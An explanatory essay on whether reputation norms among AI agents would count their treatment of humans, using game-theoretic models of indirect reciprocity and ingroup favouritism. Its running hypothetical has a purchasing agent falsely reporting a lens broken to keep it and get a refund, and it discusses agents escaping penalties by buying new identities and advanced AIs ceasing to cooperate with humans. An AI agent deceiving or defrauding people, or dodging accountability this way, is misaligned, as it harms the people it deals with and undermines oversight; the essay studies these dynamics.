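# Whether Reputation Norms Among AI Agents Would Count Their Treatment of Humans

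## What it would mean for AI agents' reputations to count the treatment of humans

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps and may deal with other agents and with people. Agents that deal with many strangers face an old problem in trade, which is that a stranger can cheat and never come back. Human markets handle this partly through reputation, and *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) proposes the same remedy for large populations of AI agents. Such a system would give agents a reason to treat one another well, but it would give them a reason to treat humans well only if an agent that exploits a human loses standing with other agents.

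Suppose a purchasing agent for a small camera shop buys a used lens for $300 from a human photographer on an online marketplace. The lens arrives in good condition, but the agent reports it broken, collects a refund and keeps the lens. The next morning, the agent looks for a carrier that will ship the shop's stock now and take payment in thirty days. Another company's freight agent, which has never dealt with the shop, has to decide whether to extend credit. It may or may not consider the photographer's loss when it decides.

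### Direct and indirect reciprocity

If the photographer sold the shop a lens every month, she could punish the agent herself by refusing the next sale. This is direct reciprocity, in which two parties meet repeatedly and each responds to the other's past conduct. In indirect reciprocity, reputation sustains cooperation, as when A helps B because A has learned that B helped others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that direct reciprocity needs only each individual's own memories, while indirect reciprocity draws on the collective memory of a group. Indirect reciprocity suits markets of strangers because it doesn't require the same two individuals to meet again, a point Nowak and Sigmund (1998) made in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*.

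In the standard model, the donation game, a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Let c = 1 and b = 3. If two players each help the other once, each gives up 1, receives 3 and comes out 2 ahead. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing saves a player 1 whatever the other does, so in a single anonymous encounter, a player who cares only about their own payoff refuses.

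Repetition between the same two players changes the incentives, because a player who saves 1 today may lose 2 in every later round. In the indirect version, any two players meet at most once, so the victim cannot retaliate and someone else has to impose the penalty. The lens case fits this version only loosely. Honest payment corresponds to helping and the false refund to refusing, but a refused recipient merely gets nothing, whereas the photographer has lost a lens.

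### Three ways to judge the same act

An observer is anyone who sees or hears of an act and updates the actor's reputation. The observer judges the act good or bad using an assessment rule, which the modelling papers also call a social norm. Three rules matter most here. Under image scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. Under simple standing, only refusing to help a recipient with a good reputation is bad. Under stern judging, it is good to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and bad to do the opposite.

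| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) makes explicit that the rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation. Under image scoring, the purchasing agent loses its good reputation for cheating the photographer with the false refund, whatever her own reputation. Under simple standing, it loses its good reputation only if observers consider her good. Under stern judging, if observers consider her bad, the agent gets a good reputation for cheating her and would have gotten a bad one for paying her honestly. But she may have no reputation at all in a record that agents keep about agents.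 Models with only two reputations don't cover that case, so whoever builds the record has to choose a default.

Image scoring therefore looks like the safest rule for humans, provided that deals with humans are recorded. It is also the weakest at sustaining cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) explain in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that this is because anyone who punishes a cheat by refusing to help them gets a worse reputation. Their review also describes simulations in which unconditional helpers multiply by chance until defectors can exploit them.

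Learning agents have the same problem. Chiva Gil let 500 simple agents learn by trial and error, with a central system assigning their reputations. Under simple standing and stern judging, the agents learned to cooperate selectively with partners in good standing, but under image scoring they collapsed into mutual defection. In *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), 64 simulated tribes of 64 members each lived under different rules. The losers of conflicts between tribes shifted towards the winners' rule, and stern judging prevailed.

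None of these populations contained anything like a human outsider, so the results are only indirect evidence about the lens case. Still, they suggest that if agents adopt a rule because it sustains cooperation among themselves, the rule will probably take the recipient's standing into account. Under such a rule, a human would need a standing that the agents recognise.

### From a harm to a lost contract

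Four things must happen before the photographer's loss can affect the freight agent's decision. Someone must notice the cheating, a report of it must appear where other agents will see it, those agents must judge the act bad, and they must treat the purchasing agent worse because of it.

It can be hard for people to notice that an agent has lied to them. The photographer may well believe that the lens broke in the post. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude agents bargained over the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs of the same market, the researchers secretly gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for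 $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point. This was ordinary bargaining among colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody cheated. But if people overlook a worse price, they could also miss a competent lie about a broken lens.

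Suppose the photographer does find out. Models usually assume that such information spreads easily. In the simulations of Pacheco and colleagues, a witness assigns the new reputation and it spreads through the tribe without error. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the channel as gossip, in which the recipient or a bystander sends an evaluation that feeds a public record for future partners. The photographer would more likely complain to the marketplace, where human shoppers read reviews, while the freight agent might consult only a registry of jobs that agents have done for one another. The platform design proposed in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) has scores for reliability, quality, safety and speed, and her complaint doesn't clearly fit any of them. The shop could also retire the agent and start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats easily created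 identities as a general weakness of reputation in agent markets, since an owner can use them both to replace an agent after misconduct and to fake good ratings.

Even when a report reaches the right observers, they have to believe it. Sellers sometimes lie about buyers, and Nowak and Sigmund (2005) note that gossip can spread false rumours as well as true ones. The freight agent may find two accounts of the lens, one from a human it knows nothing about and one from an agent with a long record of paid invoices. Such disagreement does damage beyond the single case. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) reviews models in which cooperation thrives when everyone shares one view of each player and can collapse when individuals hold private and conflicting views. Even if the observers believe the photographer, their verdict still depends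 on their assessment rule and on the standing they give her.

A bad reputation affects an agent only if others act on it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) splits a social norm into an assessment rule, which sets the actor's new reputation, and an action rule, which determines what a donor does given the reputations. A norm can therefore lower an agent's reputation without changing how others treat it. The freight agent needs to know whether the shop will pay its carriers, and a fraud against a human bears on that only if agents that cheat humans also tend to cheat agents. If experience shows that they do not, the freight agent can record the fraud as bad and still extend the credit. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists access to partners among the things a reputation can determine, and the prospect of keeping that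 access would make honesty worthwhile for the purchasing agent.

The donation game gives a rough idea of how well the chain has to work. Cheating saves the agent c = 1. If there is a probability q that a later partner learns of the cheating, condemns it and withholds a benefit of b = 3, cheating also loses the agent 3q on average. Honesty therefore leaves the agent better off only when q exceeds 1/3, or c/b in general. If each of the four steps succeeds three times in four, given that the earlier ones did, q is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32, and cheating is still slightly better. With ten later partners who each offer the same benefit, the threshold falls to 1/30, and a q of 0.32 is more than enough. But if one of the steps never succeeds for human victims, q is zero and adding partners does not help.

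### Cooperation among agents and the inclusion of humans

The hope that advanced AI systems will treat humans well often rests on the observation that agents benefit from cooperating. The economist Scott Sumner argued, in a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) that Sumner's argument contains two claims. The first is that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, in part because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours. The second is that these entities will cooperate with humans, among others. McCluskey gives the first claim a probability above 90% and is mostly concerned about the second.

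McCluskey's reason is that people measure the two trends differently. They measure the gains from cooperation by fairly objective criteria, such as GDP and life expectancy. The moral circle, the set of beings whose treatment a community regards as a moral matter, seems to have widened too, but people measure its growth by their current moral standards, so a passing fashion looks as good as lasting progress. He suspects that the circle has widened mostly because people pragmatically weighed benefits and drawbacks, with a modest contribution from principled altruism. He suggests looking at how humans treat cats and chickens. He has the impression that greater intelligence has not made that treatment more ethical, though greater wealth has slightly. Most people know the objections to factory farming but still respond mainly to the price of chicken. Whether humans stay inside the AI systems'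 circle would then depend on such things as how burdensome it is to deal with humans and whether the systems have altruistic goals of their own.

The donation game shows why reputation could sustain cooperation among AI agents without counting how they treat humans. In a population of agents that keep perfect records of how they treat one another but none of how they treat humans, two agents that each help the other once still gain 2 apiece, and an agent that cheats another agent still loses its partners. Their cooperation is as stable as in a model without humans. An agent that cheats a human gains 1 and loses nothing, because the human is not one of the donors whose help it will need, and those donors never hear about the cheating. Since exploiting humans does not weaken the agents' cooperation, the benefits of that cooperation give them no reason to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the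 Center for AI Safety, has argued that reputation among AI systems would leave humans out.

Agents might also treat humans decently for reasons unrelated to their own reputations. Sumner claimed in a later debate that an AI system would probably have better ethics if its makers failed to align it with their own values than if they succeeded. McCluskey discusses this view in *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025). If Sumner is right, humans could fare well even where no agent's reputation depended on it. Humans might also be protected by having agents of their own. If the photographer had sold through an agent, the fraud would have been against that agent and would have gone on a record that other agents already read. A reputation system that ignores humans might therefore still protect those whom agents represent, but it would leave people who deal in person exposed.

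### Why the question is practical in 2026

AI agents with different owners have begun to interact in markets and on platforms. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) reports that on 13 November OpenAI announced a payment feature that lets its agents buy things for users, who approve each transaction. Meta and others are also releasing shopping agents, though Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) notes that retailers may not be ready to accept them. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its site, and Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. The sums are still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will handle $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish this year. Agents can also find one another through registries and post to one another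 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The people who design these systems are now deciding what goes into an agent's record, while humans still review most purchases.

Several kinds of evidence bear on what such records will do for humans. Formal models can show which assessment rules survive and when a community that cooperates internally exploits outsiders, but they cannot show which rule real agents will follow. Experiments with people and animals test whether those that judge third parties also judge them for how they treat outsiders. The history of moral concern covers a longer span and larger stakes, but many causes changed at once. Experiments on language models come closest to the lens case, because a researcher can change the victim from an agent to a human and hold everything else fixed, though a model's verdict in a test may differ from its conduct when money is at stake.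 Researchers can also study the conduct of agents already at work and the reputation systems that rate them, and check whether a complaint like the photographer's would leave any trace.

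## Models in which reputation stops at the edge of the group

Ingroup favouritism means cooperating more with members of one's own group than with outsiders. A small change to a reputation system is enough to produce it. For example, image scoring produces it if an act towards an outsider never lowers anyone's score.

Suppose a member with a good score meets an outsider, again with c = 1 and b = 3. She gives up 1 if she helps, but she keeps her good score whether she helps or not. The members she meets later look only at her score, so they will treat her the same either way, and she will never meet the outsider again. Refusing therefore leaves her 1 better off. Refusing a fellow member also saves her 1, but it ruins her score and can lose her the 3 that a later member would have given her. A player who cares only about her own payoff therefore helps members and refuses outsiders, even if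 she feels no hostility towards them. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues similarly attributed the favouritism in their experiments to people's expectation that reputation works only inside the group.

A member whose score is already bad might still help an outsider if doing so could repair the score. A registry that lists only the jobs agents do for one another would remove even this reason, because it would not record acts towards outsiders.

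The argument assumes that outsiders cannot punish her for the refusal. If they kept their own record, they could warn one another about her or her whole group.

### Separate rules for members and outsiders

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled outsiders who can do this. The population consists of many large groups. In each round, chance picks a donor and a recipient, who belong to the same group with probability r. A donor knows the personal reputation of every fellow member but knows an outsider only by the reputation of the outsider's group. Social psychologists call the underlying habit outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see outsiders as more alike than they are. Observers use three assessment rules:

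| Rule | Who judges | What they judge | Whose reputation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | The donor's own group | Helping or refusing a fellow member | The donor's |
| Border rule | The donor's own group | Helping or refusing an outsider | The donor's |
| External rule | Other groups | Helping or refusing someone outside the donor's group | That of the donor's whole group |

Each rule labels four cases as good or bad, since the donor may help or refuse and the recipient, or the recipient's group, may be good or bad. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each rule and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combined norms. Donors can always help, never help, help only the good or help only the bad, and they choose separately for members and outsiders, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 ways to behave. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norm and behaviour to find those in which nobody gains by behaving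 differently.

Refusing everyone is stable under every norm. The combinations with some cooperation are stable against a lone deviant only if br > c. A donor who refuses a fellow member saves c. Outsiders do not look at her personal reputation, so she loses b only if the next person who could help her is a fellow member, which happens with probability r. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of all encounters must take place within the group for these combinations to be stable.

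Masuda then tested whether a whole group of deviants could do better than the rest. Among the combinations that also pass this test, 270 give full cooperation within groups. In 18 of them donors always help outsiders too, in 12 they help outsiders half the time, and in the remaining 240 they never do. These counts do not show that favouritism is the more likely outcome, because Masuda compared the combinations at equilibrium and did not model how a population would reach any of them.

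In all 270 combinations, the internal rule is simple standing, stern judging or shunning (under which any dealing with a bad recipient is bad). None uses image scoring internally. The group in the simple example above would therefore have to judge its own members by one of these more discerning rules for its cooperation to last.

For full cooperation, the border rule must also be one of these three, and the external rule must be simple standing or stern judging. Members then condemn a fellow member who refuses an outsider from a group in good standing, even though the refusal doesn't harm them directly. Masuda attributes this to the damage the refusal would do to their group's reputation, which every member depends on when meeting outsiders.

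Complete favouritism depends on a double standard, meaning that the same act is judged differently when its recipient is an outsider rather than a member. A donor who refuses a good member becomes bad under the internal rule, but one who refuses an outsider stays good under the border rule. Donors who never help outsiders therefore keep good reputations in their own group. This can happen under any of the 16 external rules, because donors ignore other groups' reputations.

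Favouritism leaves everyone in the model worse off. If half of all encounters are within the group, a player's average payoff per round is 2 under full cooperation, 1.5 when donors help outsiders half the time and 1 when they never do. Even so, no member gains by being kinder to outsiders while the norm stays the same. No norm makes both favouritism and full cooperation stable, and Masuda concludes that there is no point in advising people to treat outsiders better unless observers also change how they judge. In the case of the purchasing agent that cheated the photographer, the freight agent and others like it would have to start counting frauds against humans when they judge other agents.

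If observers must use one rule for all three purposes, only full cooperation survives, with simple standing or stern judging as the rule. Complete favouritism fails because it needs a refusal to be bad inside the group and good at its border. It fails even if every group starts with a bad reputation, when refusing outsiders is good under either rule. Observers occasionally give a group a good reputation by mistake, and under the common rule players then do better by helping that group's members, so refusing all outsiders is no longer the best reply. Partial favouritism fails because it needs simple standing or stern judging at the border but image scoring or shunning as the external rule. If only the internal and border rules match, partial favouritism can persist, and if only the border and external rules match, complete favouritism can.

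It seems designers of agent registries could apply this by requiring that a false refund claim count the same whether the seller was an agent or a human. It works in Masuda's model partly because everyone has the same information about each group.

### One rule but separate records

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, removed the double standard and still found favouritism. In their model, all players judge everyone by the same rule, and donors consider only a recipient's reputation, not their group. The groups differ only in their records of players' reputations, because each group has its own observer, who judges every act and shares the verdict only with that group. Each observer independently makes a mistake with probability μ, so one group may consider a player good while another considers the same player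 bad.

A group in this sense is a set of players who read the same record. Agents that consult a job registry and people who read marketplace reviews would be two groups, but a human and an agent who both read the marketplace reviews would belong to the same group.

Let θ be the share of encounters that take place within a group, and suppose that everyone helps exactly those whom their own group considers good. Under simple standing, the probability of helping is 1 − μ for a fellow member and about 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ for an outsider. Under stern judging it is 1 − μ for a member and 1/2 for an outsider, and under image scoring it is 1/2 for both. With an error rate of μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the results are:

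| Rule | Help within the group | Help for outsiders | Help overall | Stable with b = 3 and c = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Simple standing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | No |
| Stern judging | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | Yes |

An error rate of 1% can halve cooperation between groups. Under stern judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping recipients with good reputations or refusing those with bad ones. If the donor and the observer read different records, and the records disagree about the recipient, a donor who acts on her own record gets a bad reputation whether she helps or refuses.

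Suppose the agents' registry wrongly lists a human seller as bad, while the human marketplace lists her as good. An agent that refuses to deal with her becomes bad in the marketplace's record, and a human who deals honestly with her becomes bad in the agents' registry. The two records now disagree about that agent and that human too, which damages the reputation of whoever deals with them next. The original mistake therefore spreads to people and agents who have never met the seller. A lower error rate μ delays this process but does not change the end result, which is why μ does not appear in the figure of 1/2.

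Under simple standing, unlike stern judging, a donor who deals with someone the observer considers bad gets a good reputation whether she helps or refuses. The human who dealt honestly with the wrongly listed seller would therefore keep a good reputation in the agents' registry. A disagreement does damage only when a donor refuses someone the observer considers good, so the gap between members and outsiders stays at two percentage points.

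Simple standing is the gentler rule, but it is also the less stable one here, which is bad for outsiders. Players who condition their help on reputation can persist under it only if 1 < b/c < 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5 the upper limit is 2, and the running example has b/c = 3. Players who help everybody can then spread, because they never earn a bad reputation in another group by refusing someone that group considers good. Their advantage is tiny, about μ/θ × [b(1 − θ) − c] = 0.01 per round. With b/c = 3, simple standing would resist these unconditional helpers only if more than two thirds of encounters were within the group. Outsiders would do well in a population of such helpers while it lasted, but defectors can easily exploit them.

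Stern judging has a different condition. If there are M groups and θ is at least 1/M, the ratio b/c must exceed

(M − 1)(1 + θ) / [1 + (M − 3)θ + Mθ²].

At θ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 for two groups and about 1.93 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of groups grows. A ratio of 3 exceeds the threshold in every case. So with these numbers, a population that helps outsiders half the time is stable, but one that helps them 97% of the time is not.

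The bias under stern judging is milder than the complete favouritism that a double standard can sustain. Nakamura and Masuda found that separate records alone never lead players to refuse all outsiders. But the bias can arise without anyone intending it, and a designer who checked the assessment rule for unfairness to humans would find none. A common rule is enough to prevent stable favouritism in Masuda's model, where group reputations are public, but not where each group keeps its own record. Kawakatsu and colleagues' model likewise produced favouritism when each group shared its own view of everyone, but not when the whole population shared one view or each individual kept a private one.

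### Which rule wins when groups compete

Groups might abandon stern judging if it put them at a disadvantage. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) tested this in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* by letting players switch to the group of someone who earns more. Each group still has its own record, but may also have its own rule. When one of two equally large groups uses stern judging and the other simple standing, with error rates of 2%, each group considers 96% of its own members good. The simple-standing group considers 83% of the stern judges good, while the stern judges consider only 75% of the simple-standing group good.

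Group 1 grows from an equal split if

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0,

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares how well members of each group treat one another. The second compares how much help each group gets from the other. With the stern judges as group 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the sum is 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The stern judges grow because the more tolerant group helps them more often than they help it. They can start as a minority and still take over, provided that the minority isn't too small, and they do better still when people deal mostly with their own group.

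This result is bad for outsiders who rely on a tolerant rule among agents, but it holds only under certain conditions. Kessinger and colleagues also studied players who use different rules and judge others individually, without a shared group record. Stern judging did poorly there, and simple standing beat the other rules over a range of benefits. Nakamura and Masuda ran a similar contest among eight or twenty groups with θ = 0.6. At b = 2 and c = 1, the groups that used stern judging earned more, but at b = 6 they earned more only once enough groups had adopted the rule. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, where the players' surroundings can improve or deteriorate, good conditions tend to favour norms that do well in encounters with outsiders, while poor conditions favour norms that maintain cooperation within the group. If all AI agents shared a registry, they would be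 close to the case in which stern judging wins. A more tolerant rule would have a better chance if agents kept their opinions private or gained a lot from each exchange.

Stern judging can also hurt agents if their own records are split. In the model of Kessinger and colleagues, cooperation among stern judges falls from 0.93 with one record to 0.71 with two. It falls further with three or more, until the population can no longer keep defectors out. Agents on rival platforms would therefore have a reason to merge their registries. This would improve cooperation among the agents, but it would not help humans if the merged registry still did not accept human testimony.

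A shared prejudice can also define a group. In the simulations in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018), players who were prejudiced against outsiders recognised one another by that prejudice and formed groups. Prejudice and cooperation evolved together, and players cooperated with insiders.

### Judging every outsider alike

If an agent can easily look up other agents but has difficulty learning about a particular human, it might fall back on a general opinion of humans. Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled the choice between stereotypes and individual reputations. In their model, an observer forms a stereotype by watching one random member of a group and applying the verdict to the whole group. A donor can use the stereotype without losing any payoff, or give up some payoff to consult the recipient's own reputation.

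In this model, using a stereotype reduces disagreement and can raise cooperation if more people share the stereotype than share the individual reputations. But stereotyping spreads when the fee is high or errors are common, and it can persist after the fee has fallen, even where the population would cooperate more without it. It also weakens the incentive that indirect reciprocity depends on, because a player whose reputation comes from a random member of her group gains almost nothing by behaving well herself. Under stern judging with fully public information, b = 3 and c = 1, defectors could invade a population whose members used stereotypes in two thirds of their decisions.

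The photographer's years of honest selling would then do little to improve her standing with agents. Likewise, if humans regarded all agents as alike, the purchasing agent's fraud would damage the reputation of agents in general, and that agent would bear only a small share of the loss.

The model in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (Stewart and Raihani, 2023) has no gossip. Players judge a group by their own experience of it, and they help a member with a probability that depends on the share of the group who helped them in the previous round. This works tolerably well in small groups. In a large group, a single defector barely changes the average, so others cannot punish defection effectively, and the robustness of cooperation falls roughly with the square of the group's size. Players could remain more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50 when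 the benefit of help was 20 times its cost, but only up to about ten when it was five times the cost. A sudden fall in the benefits of cooperation could also turn attitudes sharply negative. Group size here counts only the members a player deals with, but an agent that trades with thousands of people would still far exceed these limits. Good relations based on a general impression of humans would then be fragile, unless some other source of cooperation supported them.

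Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, where the stereotype is based on how a population behaves rather than on a label assigned in advance. In their model, rare newcomers with a different strategy sometimes ignore the recipient's own reputation and go by the overall standing of the residents. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, there are 25 stable combinations of norm and cooperative strategy when newcomers never do this, 44 when they do it a fifth of the time and 60 when they always do it. The original 25 remain stable in every case. A general impression can thus support cooperation if it reflects how the group behaves. However, the model has only one population and only the newcomers stereotype, so it does not show that residents would cooperate with an outside group on the same basis.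 Humans could benefit from such an impression only if agents had evidence of how humans in general behave.

### What outsiders can do in these models

In the models with separate groups, an outsider is a full player who gives as often as she receives and can refuse to give. In the models with third-party reputation, her group also judges others. Full cooperation in Masuda's model depends on all of this. Members monitor one another's treatment of outsiders because outsiders judge the whole group and can withhold help from it. If outsiders could not judge the group, or had no help to withhold, members would lose their reason to monitor.

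How much a player loses through favouritism depends on the same assumption. When half of all encounters cross group lines, complete favouritism cuts a player's average payoff from 2 to 1, because outsiders would have given as much as members do. Agents that exploited humans would lose that much only if humans supplied half of what the agents needed and withdrew it in response. Humans have some of this power now. The photographer can refuse to sell to agents, and retailers can block agents from their sites. But if the purchasing agent can find other sellers and gets its credit from other agents, it loses very little when she refuses.

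The photographer also differs from the outsiders in the models because she may never earn a reputation. Players in the models earn theirs as donors, and everyone takes a turn as donor. A person who deals with agents mainly as a customer or as the subject of their decisions may never do anything that an agents' registry would record, in which case she would have the registry's default standing.

Fraud is also more tempting than the refusals in these models, because the shop's agent gained a lens, while an agent that refuses a favour only saves itself the effort. The larger harm to the photographer does not by itself make other agents more likely to condemn the fraud. If humans could only receive help, so that they had none to withhold, and agents ignored their judgments, any penalty for such an act would have to come from other agents.

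## When harming a human would cost an agent its standing with other agents

Whether reputation among agents protects the photographer depends on whether the purchasing agent decides the photographer's lens is worth the risk to its standing, and whether the freight agent decides to hold the fraud against the purchasing agent.

### What the exploiting agent stands to lose

A simple model with invented numbers extends the donation game to the purchasing agent's choice. In each round, an agent in good standing gets v from other agents' cooperation and can gain an extra g by exploiting a human instead of dealing honestly. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, so an agent that expects to stay in the market for a long time has a δ close to 1. Here q is only the chance that other agents learn of the exploitation, not the chance that the agent loses a contract over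 it. The weight on harm to humans, w, is the probability that an agent known to have exploited a human gets a bad reputation for it among other agents. A bad reputation is permanent, and no agent cooperates with an agent that has one.

An honest agent in good standing gets v in every round, which is worth v/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that has lost its standing gets nothing from other agents. It also has nothing left to protect, so it exploits a human in every round and collects g/(1 − δ) in total. Losing its standing therefore costs the agent (v − g)/(1 − δ), starting in the next round. Exploiting a human now brings in g and risks that loss with probability qw. Restraint pays if g is no larger than qw × δ(v − g)/(1 − δ), which means

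qw ≥ g(1 − δ) / [δ(v − g)].

If the agent can buy a new identity for K and start again in good standing, it loses only K when its old reputation goes bad. The condition becomes

qw ≥ g / (δK).

| Situation, with v = 1 and g = 0.2 | Lowest qw at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| Patient agent (δ = 0.9) | 0.03 |
| Impatient agent (δ = 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Patient agent that can buy a new identity for 0.5 | 0.44 |
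| Patient agent that can buy a new identity for 0.2 | None is high enough |

Even if other agents learn of only one fraud in ten, a w of 0.28 is enough to deter a patient agent with one lasting identity. An impatient agent facing the same odds would cheat even if every observer condemned the fraud. Being able to change identities easily weakens deterrence more than impatience does here, and owners of software agents can usually do so. A registry could raise K by making newcomers wait before anyone gives them credit, though honest newcomers would have to wait too.

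If w = 0, the left side of both conditions is zero, and neither patience nor perfect detection makes restraint worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on what observers do. The freight agent would need a reason to give up a useful customer over a harm to someone else.

### Fraud against humans as a warning to agents

The freight agent might refuse the shop out of self-interest, if agents that cheat humans also tend to cheat agents. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 agents cheat other agents, and that 80 of those 100 also exploit humans. If 10% of the other 900 exploit humans, that adds 90, so 80 of the 170 agents that exploit humans, or 47%, also cheat agents. If instead 80% of the 900 exploit humans, the share is 80 of 800, or 10%. This is the same as the share of cheats among all agents, so the freight agent would learn nothing about whether the shop cheats agents from knowing that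 it exploited a human.

Suppose a shipment costs the freight agent $100 to carry and the agent bills the shop $130. The agent gains $30 if the shop pays and loses $100 if the shop does not. At a 47% risk of cheating it expects to lose about $31, and at 10% it expects to make $17. It breaks even at 23%. It should therefore refuse exploiters of humans in the first population and serve them in the second.

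*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the main objection to relying on this signal. It compares an AI that takes human property to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief. Honest farmers collect eggs as often as dishonest ones do, so observers learn nothing from it about how a farmer treats people. An AI could likewise respect other AIs' property and ignore humans' property without inconsistency.

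The comparison is convincing if nearly all agents already exploit humans, but less so if few do. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) suggests that vegetarians may signal cooperativeness through their concern for animals. People do seem to judge character by how someone treats animals. In Vallstrom's account, a signal need not be costly, but it must correlate with a type, and the same signal may correlate with cooperativeness in one environment and with uncooperativeness in another.

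Agents may also give little weight to how another agent treats humans if they have better evidence of its honesty. The If Anyone Builds It essay suggests that AIs may be able to check for honesty directly by inspecting one another's minds. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), doubts that this would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But the freight agent could use payment records instead. Suppose that the shop's long record of paid bills has already reduced the chance that it cheats agents from 10% to 1%. Even in the population where exploiting a human is a strong warning, news of the fraud raises that chance to only 7.5%, well below the 23% at which the freight agent would refuse. An agent with a good payment history could then defraud humans and keep its credit, so the threat of losing credit would mostly restrain newcomers.

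### Two states that sustain themselves

The value of w and the number of agents that exploit humans depend on each other. With the numbers above, the freight agent refuses a known exploiter as long as fewer than about 30% of the otherwise honest agents exploit humans. This gives two states in which no agent gains by acting differently.

In one state, few honest agents exploit humans, so observers treat exploitation as a warning and w is high. Suppose w = 1 and one fraud in ten is discovered, so qw = 0.1. This deters patient agents, which need 0.03, but not impatient ones, which need 0.25. Impatient agents also have more reason to cheat other agents, since they care less about future business. The agents that still exploit humans are therefore mostly the ones that carriers should avoid, so the warning stays accurate. Restraint also brings a small benefit, because an agent that has not exploited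 humans has only a 2.4% chance of being a cheat.

In the other state, most agents exploit humans, and observers correctly infer nothing about an agent from its doing so. A freight agent that refused the shop would give up $17 and gain nothing. A purchasing agent that dealt honestly with the photographer would give up the lens and look no more reliable than its competitors. Agents with the same abilities and goals can end up in either state, so it matters a great deal which one the first large agent markets settle into, and early habits could persist after the reasons for them have gone.

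This assumes that agents do not distinguish too finely between potential victims. If an agent is honest with everybody because it is patient, its conduct towards humans is evidence of how it treats other agents. But if developers train agents to be scrupulous with business partners and say nothing about members of the public, even a patient agent's conduct towards humans could be a poor guide to how it treats other agents.

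### People who can still refuse or punish

Humans could also deter the fraud themselves. Suppose no agent cares about it, so w = 0, but people discover one fraud in ten and then refuse to deal with the culprit for good. With g = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, an agent does better by refraining if honest business with humans is worth at least 0.22 a round, about a fifth of what other agents' cooperation is worth. People would have to share what they know for this to work, since the photographer is only one seller.

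People can also give observers a reason to care. If human customers avoid carriers that work for known fraudsters, the freight agent has to compare its expected $17 with the business it might lose. A 2% chance of losing a customer worth $1,000 is an expected loss of $20, which would be enough to make it refuse. Members of a group in Masuda's model policed one another for a similar reason. The humans who run the freight agent's company may also not want to be associated with the shop, or may face legal trouble if they are. In 2026, pressure from people is probably the most reliable reason for agents to count harm to humans, because people own the agents, supply much of what they buy and can shut them out of a marketplace.

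This reason is also the most likely to weaken as AI systems improve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that reciprocity makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because they have no strong reciprocal relationship with them. He expects AIs far more capable than any human to gain little from working with humans, though they could still gain from working with one another. The If Anyone Builds It essay imagines a city whose initial laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions, and predicts that humans would soon hold almost all the power there anyway.

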